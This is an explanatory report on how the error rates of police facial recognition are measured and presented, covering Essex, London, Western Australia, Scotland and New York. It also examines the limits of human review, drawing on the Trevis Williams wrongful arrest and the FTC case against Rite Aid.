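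### The pause in Essex

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the public learned of this in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The force told journalists that it had paused because the Cambridge study indicated a potential bias. Jennings gives the same reason but adds that the pause followed three false alerts in nine days.

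During the pause the force asked Corsight to improve the algorithm, and the company says it has since reduced the disparity in identifications. Corsight also changed the settings so that the system ignores a passer-by's face until it is 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, so its figures appear to describe the software before these changes, and only a new test could show their effect. The force has resumed using the system, with 22 deployments by the time of Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*.

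The Cambridge team had suggested a threshold below 55. The force kept 55, partly on the advice of Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a public account of both studies, reports that Taylor considered a threshold of 51, which would find another 1.7% of listed people but raise false alarms by 0.23%. He thought this was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% can only refer to the laboratory's list of 180,000, because the whole FPIR on the shorter lists is below 0.23%. On Essex's list of about 2,000 images, the change would add about one false alert per 39,000 passers-by.

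Taylor's conclusion still holds after the correction. In a crowd of 100,000 with 20 listed people, the lower threshold would, on average, find about a third of a person more and produce two or three more false alerts. That is seven or eight extra false alerts for each extra person found.

Essex Police read other results less carefully. They write that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. The laboratory found no significant difference at a threshold of 55, but it did find one at 50 and below, and the Cambridge team drew attention to its four cases out of six. On its website, the force also puts the likelihood of a false alert at "less than 0.2%", which it equates to fewer than one per 57,000 faces, although 0.2% is one in 500. The force seems to have combined the laboratory's rate for 180,000 images with its projection for 1,800.

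### Why NIST's rankings are about misses

Most claims about the accuracy of face recognition come from NIST, which tests algorithms as developers submit them. Its one-to-many evaluation uses galleries of up to 12 million people, so it can measure much rarer errors than a test with a few hundred recruits.

In its best-known ranking, NIST still sets each algorithm's threshold to give an FPIR of 0.3% and then counts the misses. An algorithm could cut its misses almost to zero by matching everybody, so a ranking by misses means little unless the false positive rates are equal. Every algorithm in the ranking therefore has the same FPIR, which NIST chose. Policing Insight, a news site about policing, reports that the top 16 algorithms all miss fewer than 1% of people at that setting. NIST could just as well hold the misses at 1% and rank the algorithms by false positives, which would give vendors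 a different number to advertise.

An FPIR of 0.3% is a demanding standard for a gallery of 1.6 million images. It corresponds to an FMR of roughly two in a billion, if the comparisons are independent, and an algorithm that still finds 99% of people at that setting is very good. But when a police force uses the algorithm, the FPIR depends on the force's own threshold, watchlist and cameras. A live system running at 0.3% would mistakenly flag 300 people in every 100,000, three times the College of Policing's suggested limit.

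### Differences between groups in the American tests

NIST measures differences between demographic groups separately. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, it found that false-positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while missed-match rates varied much less. Most algorithms made more false matches for women than for men, and more for African and East Asian faces than for eastern European ones. Several algorithms from Chinese developers made few false matches on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Some of the one-to-many algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups, so a buyer has to look up the results for the particular product.

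Essex Police relied on figures of this kind when it chose Corsight. Jennings lists the FMRs that the company attributed to NIST's tests in July 2022, at a threshold that gives an FMR of one in 1,000 for white men:

| Group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0011 |
| White men | 0.0010 |
| Black men | 0.0007 |
| White women | 0.0005 |

The assessment subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and calls the result, 0.0006, the "bias differential". This was the lowest of any algorithm at the time. But when the rates are small, subtraction makes almost any disparity look tiny. The false-match rate for Black women was 2.2 times the rate for white women, which is still a modest disparity compared with those in the 2019 study.

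The larger problem is the threshold. An FMR of one in 1,000 may be acceptable for a one-to-one check, but against a watchlist of 2,000 it would produce an average of two false matches per passer-by, and about 86% of the crowd would set off an alert. No police force would use that setting in the street, so the company's figures give little idea of the disparity there. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, at a threshold of 45, the FPIR for Black women was about 22 times that for white men. The two tests used different versions of the software and different photographs, so neither refutes the other. The origin of the company's figures is also in some doubt. Computer Weekly reports that NIST held no information to support them or the claim that the algorithm was the least biased.

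Corsight also took part in a US Department of Homeland Security test of algorithms in September 2022, held in conditions meant to resemble a busy checkpoint. According to Jennings, its software achieved a "True Identification Rate" of 99.8% overall and more than 99.3% for every group of skin tones. Both figures measure how often the software found the right person. They leave out false matches for people who are not on file, the error that matters most to a passer-by. Cognitec's software, used without any threshold, found the right person just as often.

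### How a tester's choices can flatter a system

**Image quality.** *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.0001% and a false-negative rate of 0.06% for face recognition, and says that it outperforms many traditional forensic methods when the images are high quality. Police often have to use lower-quality images. A false alert in Essex in October 2024 involved a thumbnail uploaded in place of the original photograph, and one in August 2025 involved a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. The sharp, same-day photographs in the laboratory's test probably raised its TPIR, but they did not affect the FPIR because the run that counted false alerts left them out. The other 180,000 images were all custody photographs, so that run did not measure the effect of adding thumbnails or pictures from families.

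A short watchlist produces few false alerts, so a vendor that tests with 500 images can truthfully report none. The list's make-up also matters, because false matches tend to be between people of the same sex and ethnicity. Black women made up one-sixth of the laboratory's list. If all false matches stayed within a group, a force whose list was 2% Black women would wrongly flag Black women about an eighth as often as the laboratory did. A force whose list was 60% white men would wrongly flag white men 3.6 times as often. A balanced list allows a fair comparison between groups, but a force can't apply the results to its own list unless it knows that list's make-up. Essex Police do not normally collect this information because, they say, they choose who goes on the list using only crime data and intelligence.

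To find out how many passers-by resemble someone on the list, a tester needs to add subjects rather than repeat walks by the same ones. Essex Police ran its own test in July 2024, before it first used the system, with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities as subjects. The test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force concluded that this setting was safe, though it chose 55 for deployments. The laboratory later recorded 48 false alerts at 45. Its FPIR of 1.2% scales down to about one in 7,500 for a list of 2,000, so a test with a few hundred walks and a list of that length would very probably show no false alerts.

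A threshold chosen after seeing the results can always give a false-alert rate of zero if it is set just above the highest false score. In the laboratory's test, any threshold above 61 would achieve this. But that rate applies only to the 401 people and one set of photographs in the test, and the next stranger may score higher. On 26 August 2025, the Essex system wrongly matched a passer-by to a photograph of a missing child, taken from the side, with a score of 75.46, so a threshold of 63 or even 75 would not have prevented the alert. Essex Police (2026) attribute that month's false alerts to the quality of the uploaded images, but Jennings records that this file was more than twice the recommended size and that the two people looked very similar.

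## Counting false alerts in systems already in use

A controlled test covers only a few thousand walks. Real deployments scan hundreds of thousands of faces, enough to reveal errors that a test would probably miss. However, the police can check only the people the system flags.

### What to log

The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) contains most of what a log needs. It covers a trial for immigration enforcement at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with one row for each deployment. From 10 to 12 November, for example, one camera covered ten sailings with a watchlist of 1,942 and a threshold of 0.64. It scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. Other columns give the numbers of correct alerts, incorrect alerts, interventions and arrests.

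With those numbers a reader can calculate the errors per face and per alert, and knows which watchlist size and threshold they apply to. Four more items would make the log much more useful:

- the version of the software, because an update can change the error rate
- the score of each alert, from which the force could later work out how many false alerts a higher threshold would have prevented
- who judged each alert and how, since comparing two pictures on a screen is weaker evidence than taking fingerprints
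- the number of alerts that nobody resolved, for example because the person disappeared into the crowd

"Faces" also needs a definition. Someone who walks past two cameras, or past one camera twice, may count as two faces, in which case the error rate per person is higher than the rate per face.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

London, Essex and Western Australia have produced counts that can be compared. POST gives the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports on 38 deployments in Essex between October 2023 and February 2025. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a trial from June to October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations.

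| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | about 3.3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 330,000 | 0.5% (1 in 208) |
| Essex | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1 in 383,000 | 1.6% (1 in 61) |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% (1 in 32) |

(London's number of faces is worked back from the published rate of 0.0003%. Because of rounding, it could be anywhere between 2.9 and 4 million.)

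Essex has the lowest error rate per face, but the share of its alerts that were false is more than three times London's because its base rate is lower. London's cameras raised about 62 true alerts per 100,000 faces, roughly four times the figure of about 16 in Essex, so false alerts made up a smaller share of London's total.

The Western Australian police publish their result as "9 incorrect alerts (0.00065%)". The percentage is correct as a share of faces, but it appears a few lines below the total of 292 alerts, and nine out of 292 is 3.1%. Almost any live system looks good when its errors are divided by the number of faces. If all 292 alerts had been wrong, the rate per face would have been 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit that the College of Policing suggests. London and Essex would also have met that limit if all their alerts had been false.

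The share of alerts that are false can vary with the crowd, even within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 at the other deployments. If false alerts were equally common per face everywhere, one or two of the 15 would have been false. False alerts would then make up about a tenth of the alerts at the show and under 3% elsewhere, with the same software.

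The choice of whom to put on the list also affects the share of alerts that are false. The police say that 146 of the people they identified were registered sex offenders, whom officers "engaged". Without those 146 alerts, and with the same nine errors, about 6% of the alerts would have been false. Some of the nine may have been matches to sex offenders' photographs, which would lower this figure. A force can improve its share of correct alerts by listing people who are likely to walk past, whether or not it has much reason to stop them.

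A passer-by who wants to know the risk of a false alert still needs the rate per face. If a police force publishes the three raw counts, readers can calculate both that rate and the share of alerts that are false.

### How much a handful of errors can prove

All of these rates are based on ten errors or fewer, so chance has a large effect on them. The simplest case is a system that has made no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alerts in n scans is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were above about 3/n, the chance of seeing no false alerts would be less than 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

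For example, Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the system in the Holyhead trial scanned about 7,500 faces over eight deployments without an incorrect alert, and that the trial's target was a false-alert rate of 0.1%. Three divided by 7,500 is 0.04%, so the trial supports the claim that the system met its target. The 2,038 faces scanned from 10 to 12 November would not have been enough alone, because three divided by 2,038 is 0.15%. To confirm the National Physical Laboratory's projection of one in 57,000 for a short watchlist, a force would have to scan about 171,000 faces without a false alert.

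The trial gives almost no information about how many alerts are wrong. Officers intervened twice. If there were two alerts and both were right, the share of wrong alerts could still be as high as 78%. (The 3/n shortcut fails for such small numbers, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).)

When there are some errors, the range has a lower end as well. Essex had one false alert in 383,356 scans. The upper end of the range is the rate at which one error or none would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is the rate that would produce 5.57 errors on average. The lower end is the rate at which one error or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.0253 errors on average. Dividing 383,356 by each gives a range from one in 69,000 to one in 15 million. The same method gives these 95% confidence intervals:

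| | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| London | 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 700,000 | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Essex | 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 15 million | 0.04% to 8.8% |
| Western Australia | 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 336,000 | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The ranges for false alerts per face all overlap, so these counts are poor evidence that one system makes fewer errors than another. The ranges for the share of alerts that were false do not overlap between London and Western Australia, so chance probably does not explain that gap. But London had three times as many true alerts per face, which accounts for much of the gap.

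The share of false alerts measured early in a trial can be far from the final figure. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported 33 alerts, two of them incorrect. That is 6%, twice the final share, but with so few alerts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 20%.

Essex's figure also looked better than it was. Corsight presented it as an accuracy of 99.9997% and as a sign of the software's dependability. The National Physical Laboratory's projection, scaled to the 1,322 people on all the Essex watchlists combined, is about one false alert in 78,000 faces, or about five in the whole period. Essex counted one. But one in 78,000 is still within the range, so the street record does not show that the system did better than the laboratory expected. (If each deployment used a shorter list, the laboratory's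 projection would be below five anyway.)

In August 2025 the same force had three false alerts in nine days. Essex had been scanning about 10,000 faces per deployment. Even if it deployed on all nine days, a true rate of one in 383,356 would produce three or more false alerts only about one time in 500. At a rate of one in 69,000, it would happen about one time in seven. The force may also have been unlucky in the photographs it uploaded, since one poor image on a watchlist can match several strangers. The intervals in the table assume that errors are independent, so they understate the uncertainty when false alerts cluster like this.

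### Who decides that an alert was right

The intervals are also valid only if the police classified every alert correctly. In Essex, the 61 alerts led to 57 interventions, and the force counted 60 of the alerts as correct. At least three of the alerts counted as correct therefore did not lead to an intervention, unless one intervention covered two alerts. An officer may have recognised the person or decided from the pictures that the match was correct, and was probably right in most such cases. But if all three were wrong, the share of false alerts would be 6.6% instead of 1.6%, and the rate would be one false alert per 96,000 faces.

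In Western Australia, officers assessed each alert and spoke to the person to verify it before taking action. The police count 283 alerts as correct and have published 278 outcomes: 122 arrests, 146 sex offenders engaged and ten welfare checks. Some people are probably counted twice, because the early tally listed 42 outcomes from 33 alerts. At least five correct alerts therefore have no published outcome, and probably more. At the Royal Show, three arrests and seven sex offenders account for at most ten of the 15 alerts.

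Arrests are a poor measure of whether alerts identified the right person. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from 2,067 true alerts, but the other 1,105 were not necessarily doubtful, because the police may only want to check that someone is keeping to the conditions of a court order. The police can also arrest the wrong person, so an arrest does not confirm a match. The 81% error rate from London's early trials had a similar weakness, because it counted every unconfirmed match as wrong. A log with separate totals for "confirmed right", "confirmed wrong" and "not established" would let readers calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates.

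### What one force disclosed on request

In May 2026 a member of the public used the Freedom of Information Act to ask Greater Manchester Police five questions about false positives. The force replied two days later, which suggests that it already had the figures. Greater Manchester Police (2026) report one false alert from 641,533 faces, or 0.00015588%. A single error is too few to justify eight decimal places, since the 95% range for the rate runs from one in 115,000 to one in 25 million.

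The requester had asked only for errors as a share of scans, so the reply doesn't include the total number of alerts, the watchlist size or the threshold. Without the number of alerts, nobody can calculate what share of them were false. If Manchester had as many alerts per face as Essex, there were about 100, and 1% were false. If it had as many as London, there were about 400, and 0.25% were false.

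The force answered the other questions confidently too. When asked whether some ethnic groups were more likely to be falsely identified, it replied that independent tests had shown no bias and that the one person falsely identified was White British. One person cannot show whether groups are treated equally, so this answer depends entirely on the tests, which the force did not name. When asked whether the rate had changed over the months, it answered "No", but a single false identification is not enough to show whether it had.

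The requester also asked how Manchester compared with the national rate. The force replied that "there is no national rate" and that some forces had had no false alerts. POST gives a total of 4.6 million faces for England and Wales in 2024. An equivalent total of alerts and errors, with thresholds and list sizes, would reduce the uncertainty far more than any single force's figures can.

Similar requests would be more useful if they asked for counts rather than rates. For each deployment, these would be the numbers of faces scanned, alerts, alerts confirmed as wrong and alerts never resolved, along with the threshold and the size of the watchlist.

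### Missed people leave no record

None of these logs can show how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. The Western Australian system, for example, immediately deletes the data of anyone who does not trigger one. If a wanted person scores just below the threshold, the system deletes their data too, adding only one more face to the log's count and leaving no record to investigate.

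The Essex force counted 60 true alerts, but the number of listed people its system missed is unknown. If the system found 89% of listed people, as it did in the laboratory's test, about 67 of them walked past and it missed seven. If it found 51%, as it did in the Cambridge field trial, about 118 walked past and it missed 58. The published log would be the same in both cases, and so would the claimed accuracy of 99.9997%, which is calculated by counting every missed person as a correct result.

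There is good reason to delete the faces. To count the misses afterwards, the police would have to keep and identify the faces of more than a million people who had done nothing to attract attention. Sending volunteers past the cameras, as the Cambridge team did, avoids this, but it must be repeated whenever the cameras, the software or the threshold change. That may be why field counts usually come without a TPIR.

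Deleting non-matches does not change the count of false alerts, but it makes the count harder to interpret. A low count may only mean that the threshold is very high. The Western Australian police describe their threshold as "conservative" but do not give its value on their results page. The alert list held more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*. Without a threshold or a TPIR, an outsider cannot tell how many misses the police accepted to keep the number of false alerts to nine.

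### Why retrospective searches rarely yield a rate

In a live deployment, an officer can usually walk up to the person flagged and find out who they are, but a retrospective search starts with a picture of somebody who left the scene, perhaps months ago. POST notes that police forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. For most of them, there is probably no reliable way to tell whether the result was right.

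If the search produces a lead and the police interview the person without charging them, the software may have found the wrong person, or it may have found the culprit and the police lacked other evidence. If the person is convicted, the match may have been right, but the conviction does not independently confirm it if the match helped bring about the conviction. Fingerprints, DNA or a solid alibi can settle the question, but many cases have none of these. If the search produces no lead, the culprit may not be in the database, or the software may have ranked the right photograph too low for the reviewer to notice.

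Even the definition of an error is less clear when a reviewer picks from a list of candidates, because a false match is then a mistake by both the software and the reviewer. To count such mistakes, a police force would have to record every search, what the reviewer chose, and what the investigation later found.

Police Scotland recorded very little of this. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) looked at the year from April 2023 and found these totals for the two British databases that the force searches:

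| Database | Searches | Potential matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | 3,813 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Child Abuse Image Database | 193 | 24 | 12% |
| Both | 4,006 | 81 | 2% |

The commissioner concluded that the technology was "of limited overall effectiveness", because about 98% of the searches produced no potential match. A search for someone who is not on file should produce no match, so some of those results are correct and the 98% is not an error rate. Others are probably misses caused by poor photographs, but the review provides no way to separate them from the correct results. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use* reports that a software fault caused custody photographs to be saved below the recommended size, and that a sizeable portion of them could not be searched.

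No one knows how many of the 81 potential matches were right, either. The unit that runs the searches received monthly reports on the number of searches, but did not track whether they produced a match or whether a match led to any outcome. The force audited its general use of the Police National Database but not the facial searches. It kept no record of requests that supervisors turned down. Operators were told to ignore the similarity scores and trust their own judgement, to avoid deferring to the machine, but they had no standard to keep those judgements consistent. The commissioner found that the force had no data on false positives or false negatives, and that it was impossible to assess the system's reliability or fairness without such data.

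The force did not follow up the 81 leads, so it could not have calculated an error rate. If ten of them had been wrong, it could have reported the rate as 0.25% of searches or 12% of leads.

Staff who used the system agreed that it was useful, particularly for identifying abused children, and the review includes cases that support this. Members of the public had made no complaints, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because people would not normally find out that their photograph had appeared among the candidates, or that the police had looked into them and dropped the matter. The commissioner recommended that the force collect data on the searches and then decide what it could safely publish. Police Scotland replied that it would consider the recommendations in full.

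New York has a similar gap, even though the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the city's police department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), states that the department compares probe images with photographs from arrests and parole. On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general oversees the police, published a review of the department's compliance with the law. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general found that the NYPD largely complies but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for facial recognition. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

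The inspector general's report includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, with examples of how searches can be missing from the records. The Legal Aid Society (2025) alleges that an intelligence unit produced matches after the NYPD's own facial identification section had failed to find any, in one case within hours, and that the unit did not document its searches properly. It also alleges that the fire department ran searches for the police that NYPD policy would not have allowed, including one with Clearview AI's software. If these allegations by lawyers for the people arrested are right, a count based on the facial identification section's log would include a "no match" for a case in which the police did act on a match, and would omit the fire department's searches.

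The Legal Aid Society has also seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, The Chief reports. This is a minimum, since it covers only the cases that reached one organisation. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were of the right person. Daily Dot reported that the NYPD had rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 earlier recommendations related to the law, including two on how it used and audited facial recognition.

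## What happens to people who are wrongly matched, and what human checking prevents

A false match does no harm until somebody acts on it. In a British retrospective search, an operator first checks the faces that the software returns and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, as POST notes. The officer then decides whether to make further enquiries, make an arrest or drop the lead. The expected harm is a product of four quantities:

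expected harm = false matches × share that a reviewer passes × share that lead to action × cost to the person

Halving any of the four halves the harm, so a police force can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

### A worked example

Suppose a police force runs 1,000 retrospective searches in a year, and half are for people who are not in its database. The software uses no threshold and always returns the eight most similar faces, so 500 of the lists contain only strangers. Suppose also that reviewers pick a stranger from 52% of those lists, police arrest 2% of the people picked, and each innocent person arrested spends two days in custody. The 52% is the overall error rate of passport staff in an experiment described below, and the 2% is a guess.

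| Arrangement | Lists or matches to review | Wrong leads | Wrongful arrests | Days in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 500 | 260 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Trained examiners, who pick a stranger from 31% of lists | 500 | 155 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary staff, but officers must find independent evidence, so they arrest only 0.5% | 500 | 260 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| A threshold of 0.80, with reviewers who pass everything | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

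The bottom row uses Cognitec's measured FPIR of 2.7% with about 180,000 images. On these assumptions, the threshold does more good than the best reviewers, even if nobody reviews its matches properly. But with 16.5 million images, most searches for unlisted people would again return a stranger.

The four quantities are not independent. A stranger whose photograph scores above a high threshold probably looks very much like the suspect, so a reviewer is more likely to approve the match and an officer to believe it. The bottom row therefore assumes that reviewers stop no false matches.

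The harm also varies widely around the average. One innocent person who spends six months in jail loses as many days as 90 people who spend two days each, so a few long jail stays can make up most of the total. The example also leaves out lists that do contain the right person, where a reviewer may still pick the wrong one.

### How often reviewers pick the wrong face

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested human checking with the Australian Passport Office, which uses face recognition to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. An older version of Cognitec's software searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had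 to find the applicant or say that the applicant was absent, and nobody told them how many lists contained a match.

In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists right when the applicants were adults and 39% when they were children. The second experiment compared students and members of the public with passport staff, and gave everyone 18 seconds per list:

| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
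|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The ordinary staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average and typically checked about 60 lists a day, but they did no better than the untrained group. Length of service made no measurable difference. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so results depend heavily on who does the checking.

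When the applicant was absent, the examiners wrongly picked somebody about 25 percentage points less often than the others did, but when the applicant was present, they were just as likely to miss the match. Only seven examiners were tested, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 85%. The researchers could not tell whether the examiners had learned their skill or had taken the job because they already had it.

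The test's results are hard to apply directly to police work. Its photographs met passport standards, and CCTV stills are usually worse, but a detective has more than 18 seconds. Matches were also far more common in the test than in real passport work, where, by one estimate, about one application in 400 is fraudulent. Reviewers who seldom see a match may become quicker to say that there is none, which would mean fewer wrong leads but more missed matches.

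The Scottish figures suggest that police reviewers are more cautious. Only about 2% of Police Scotland's searches produced a potential match. Even if all of those matches were wrong, that would be about 20 wrong leads per 1,000 searches, compared with 260 in the worked example. With 20 wrong leads and the same 2% chance of arrest per wrong lead, the force in the example would make 0.4 wrongful arrests a year instead of 5.2.

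Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, tested whether students who scored well on standard face-matching tests also did well on the lists in the passport task. Choosing reviewers by their scores helped a little, but combining the independent answers of several people helped more. A force could have two or three reviewers judge each list without seeing one another's answers, then combine their judgments.

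### Why the most similar strangers are the hardest to reject

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even when software hasn't chosen the candidates. In an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, participants looked for a target among ten photographs, some taken only minutes after the target's picture, and made mistakes 30% of the time. White and colleagues attribute part of the higher error rate in their test to aging, since the adults' photographs were almost ten years apart. But aging cannot explain the mistakes on lists that did not contain the applicant. Those probably happened because software had chosen the faces from more than a million, whereas a person had chosen the faces in the earlier experiment from a small collection.

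Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a reviewer. A collection of 1,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A database of 16.5 million contains about 165 of them, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the list. A reviewer who can easily tell two random people apart may do badly on these candidates, because the search has already removed the easy cases.

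One result in the passport experiment fits this explanation. Participants answered 52% of lists correctly for non-white applicants and 48% for white ones, although people usually do worse with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white strangers to choose from and could probably find closer lookalikes for white applicants. The researchers had not planned this comparison and consider the explanation uncertain.

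Human reviewers are least reliable on the pairs that the software wrongly matches, because both judge by how similar the faces look. If their errors were unrelated, a reviewer who wrongly accepts one random pair in 20 would stop 95% of the software's false matches. Since their errors are related, the true figure must be lower.

### What seeing the machine's answer does

Reviewers also know that the computer has suggested a match. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled on screen as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, but in all three experiments people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

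Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, worked out how the labels have this effect. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of faces were to show the same person. Some pairs were labelled with a decision supposedly made by a computer or a human, and others had no label. The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels, so they were still looking at the faces. But the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match, and moved their ratings by a full step on the scale. Human and computer labels had the same effect, although the volunteers trusted human judgement less.

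A "match" label therefore makes a reviewer more willing to accept both true and false matches. Hiding the similarity score, or telling operators to ignore it as Police Scotland does, may reduce this effect but can't remove it, because the reviewer still knows that a search produced the faces.

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) tested whether people correct a facial recognition system's errors. In five experiments, participants judged whether pairs of faces matched, with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The help made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and failed to correct many of its errors, even when the system was wrong only about pairs that most people find easy.

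More accurate software may make people worse at catching its false matches, because they see fewer of them. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people became worse at spotting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. In London's live deployments in 2024–25, only about one alert in 208 was false, so an officer could see 200 correct alerts in a row and have little reason to doubt the next one.

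A police officer in the street also compares a photograph with a live person. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. But a police officer can also ask for a name or a bank card, which probably prevents more wrongful arrests than looking more closely at the face.

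### What the police inspectorate found

The British government has relied on these human checks. When the National Physical Laboratory found bias in Cognitec's software, the government responded in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that the police were confident that training and existing procedures protected the public. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to check whether they did.

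The inspectorate published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches on 11 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's report, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Police use intelligence to decide where to look, while evidence can help to justify an arrest or a conviction. Some investigators did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they acted inappropriately.

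The inspectors also found problems earlier in the process. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still come up as candidates.

CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is far higher than Scotland's 2%, probably because it includes every search where the software returned a possible match, while the Scottish figure includes only those where a reviewer kept one.

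About 216,000 searches therefore returned someone for a reviewer to consider. If one in 1,000 of these had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been about 216 wrongful arrests that year. At one in 10,000, there would have been about 22. The phrases "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" could describe either number. The inspection shows that the safeguard sometimes fails, but it gives no failure rate to replace the 2% guessed in the worked example.

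Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, who evaluated London's early trials, pointed out that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement.

### Trevis Williams

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that a series of checks had failed in a Manhattan case. That February, a woman told the police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in her building. She described him as about five feet six inches tall and 160 pounds. The police used software to compare a grainy still from a security video with their photographs of people they had arrested before. The software returned six candidates, all of them Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair.

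An investigator picked Trevis Williams. He was six feet two inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. Data from his phone showed him about 12 miles away at the time, on his way home from work in Connecticut. The police put his photograph in a line-up, and the woman identified him. They arrested him in April, and he spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The New York police say they never arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone. They technically kept to this rule, because they also had an eyewitness. But the software had searched for the faces most like the man in the video, and the witness then chose from a line-up that included one of them. An innocent man who resembles the culprit is more likely to be picked out than a random man, so the line-up added little to the evidence from the software.

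The software had not used height, weight or the phone's location, so they would have been independent checks. Comparing the woman's description with Williams's height would have taken a minute. Phone records take longer to obtain, but in this case they would have provided the same evidence before the arrest as they did afterwards.

### Rite Aid

Shops use the same technology, but their staff have less training and no detective investigates the match. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and many of the photographs were poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. When the system alerted employees to a match, they might follow the customer around the shop, order them to leave or call the police.

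In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, filed a complaint alleging that the system had produced thousands of false matches. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, they called the police on a Black woman because of an alert for someone whom employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Anyone who compared the two people would have seen the mistake, but human checking did not prevent the call.

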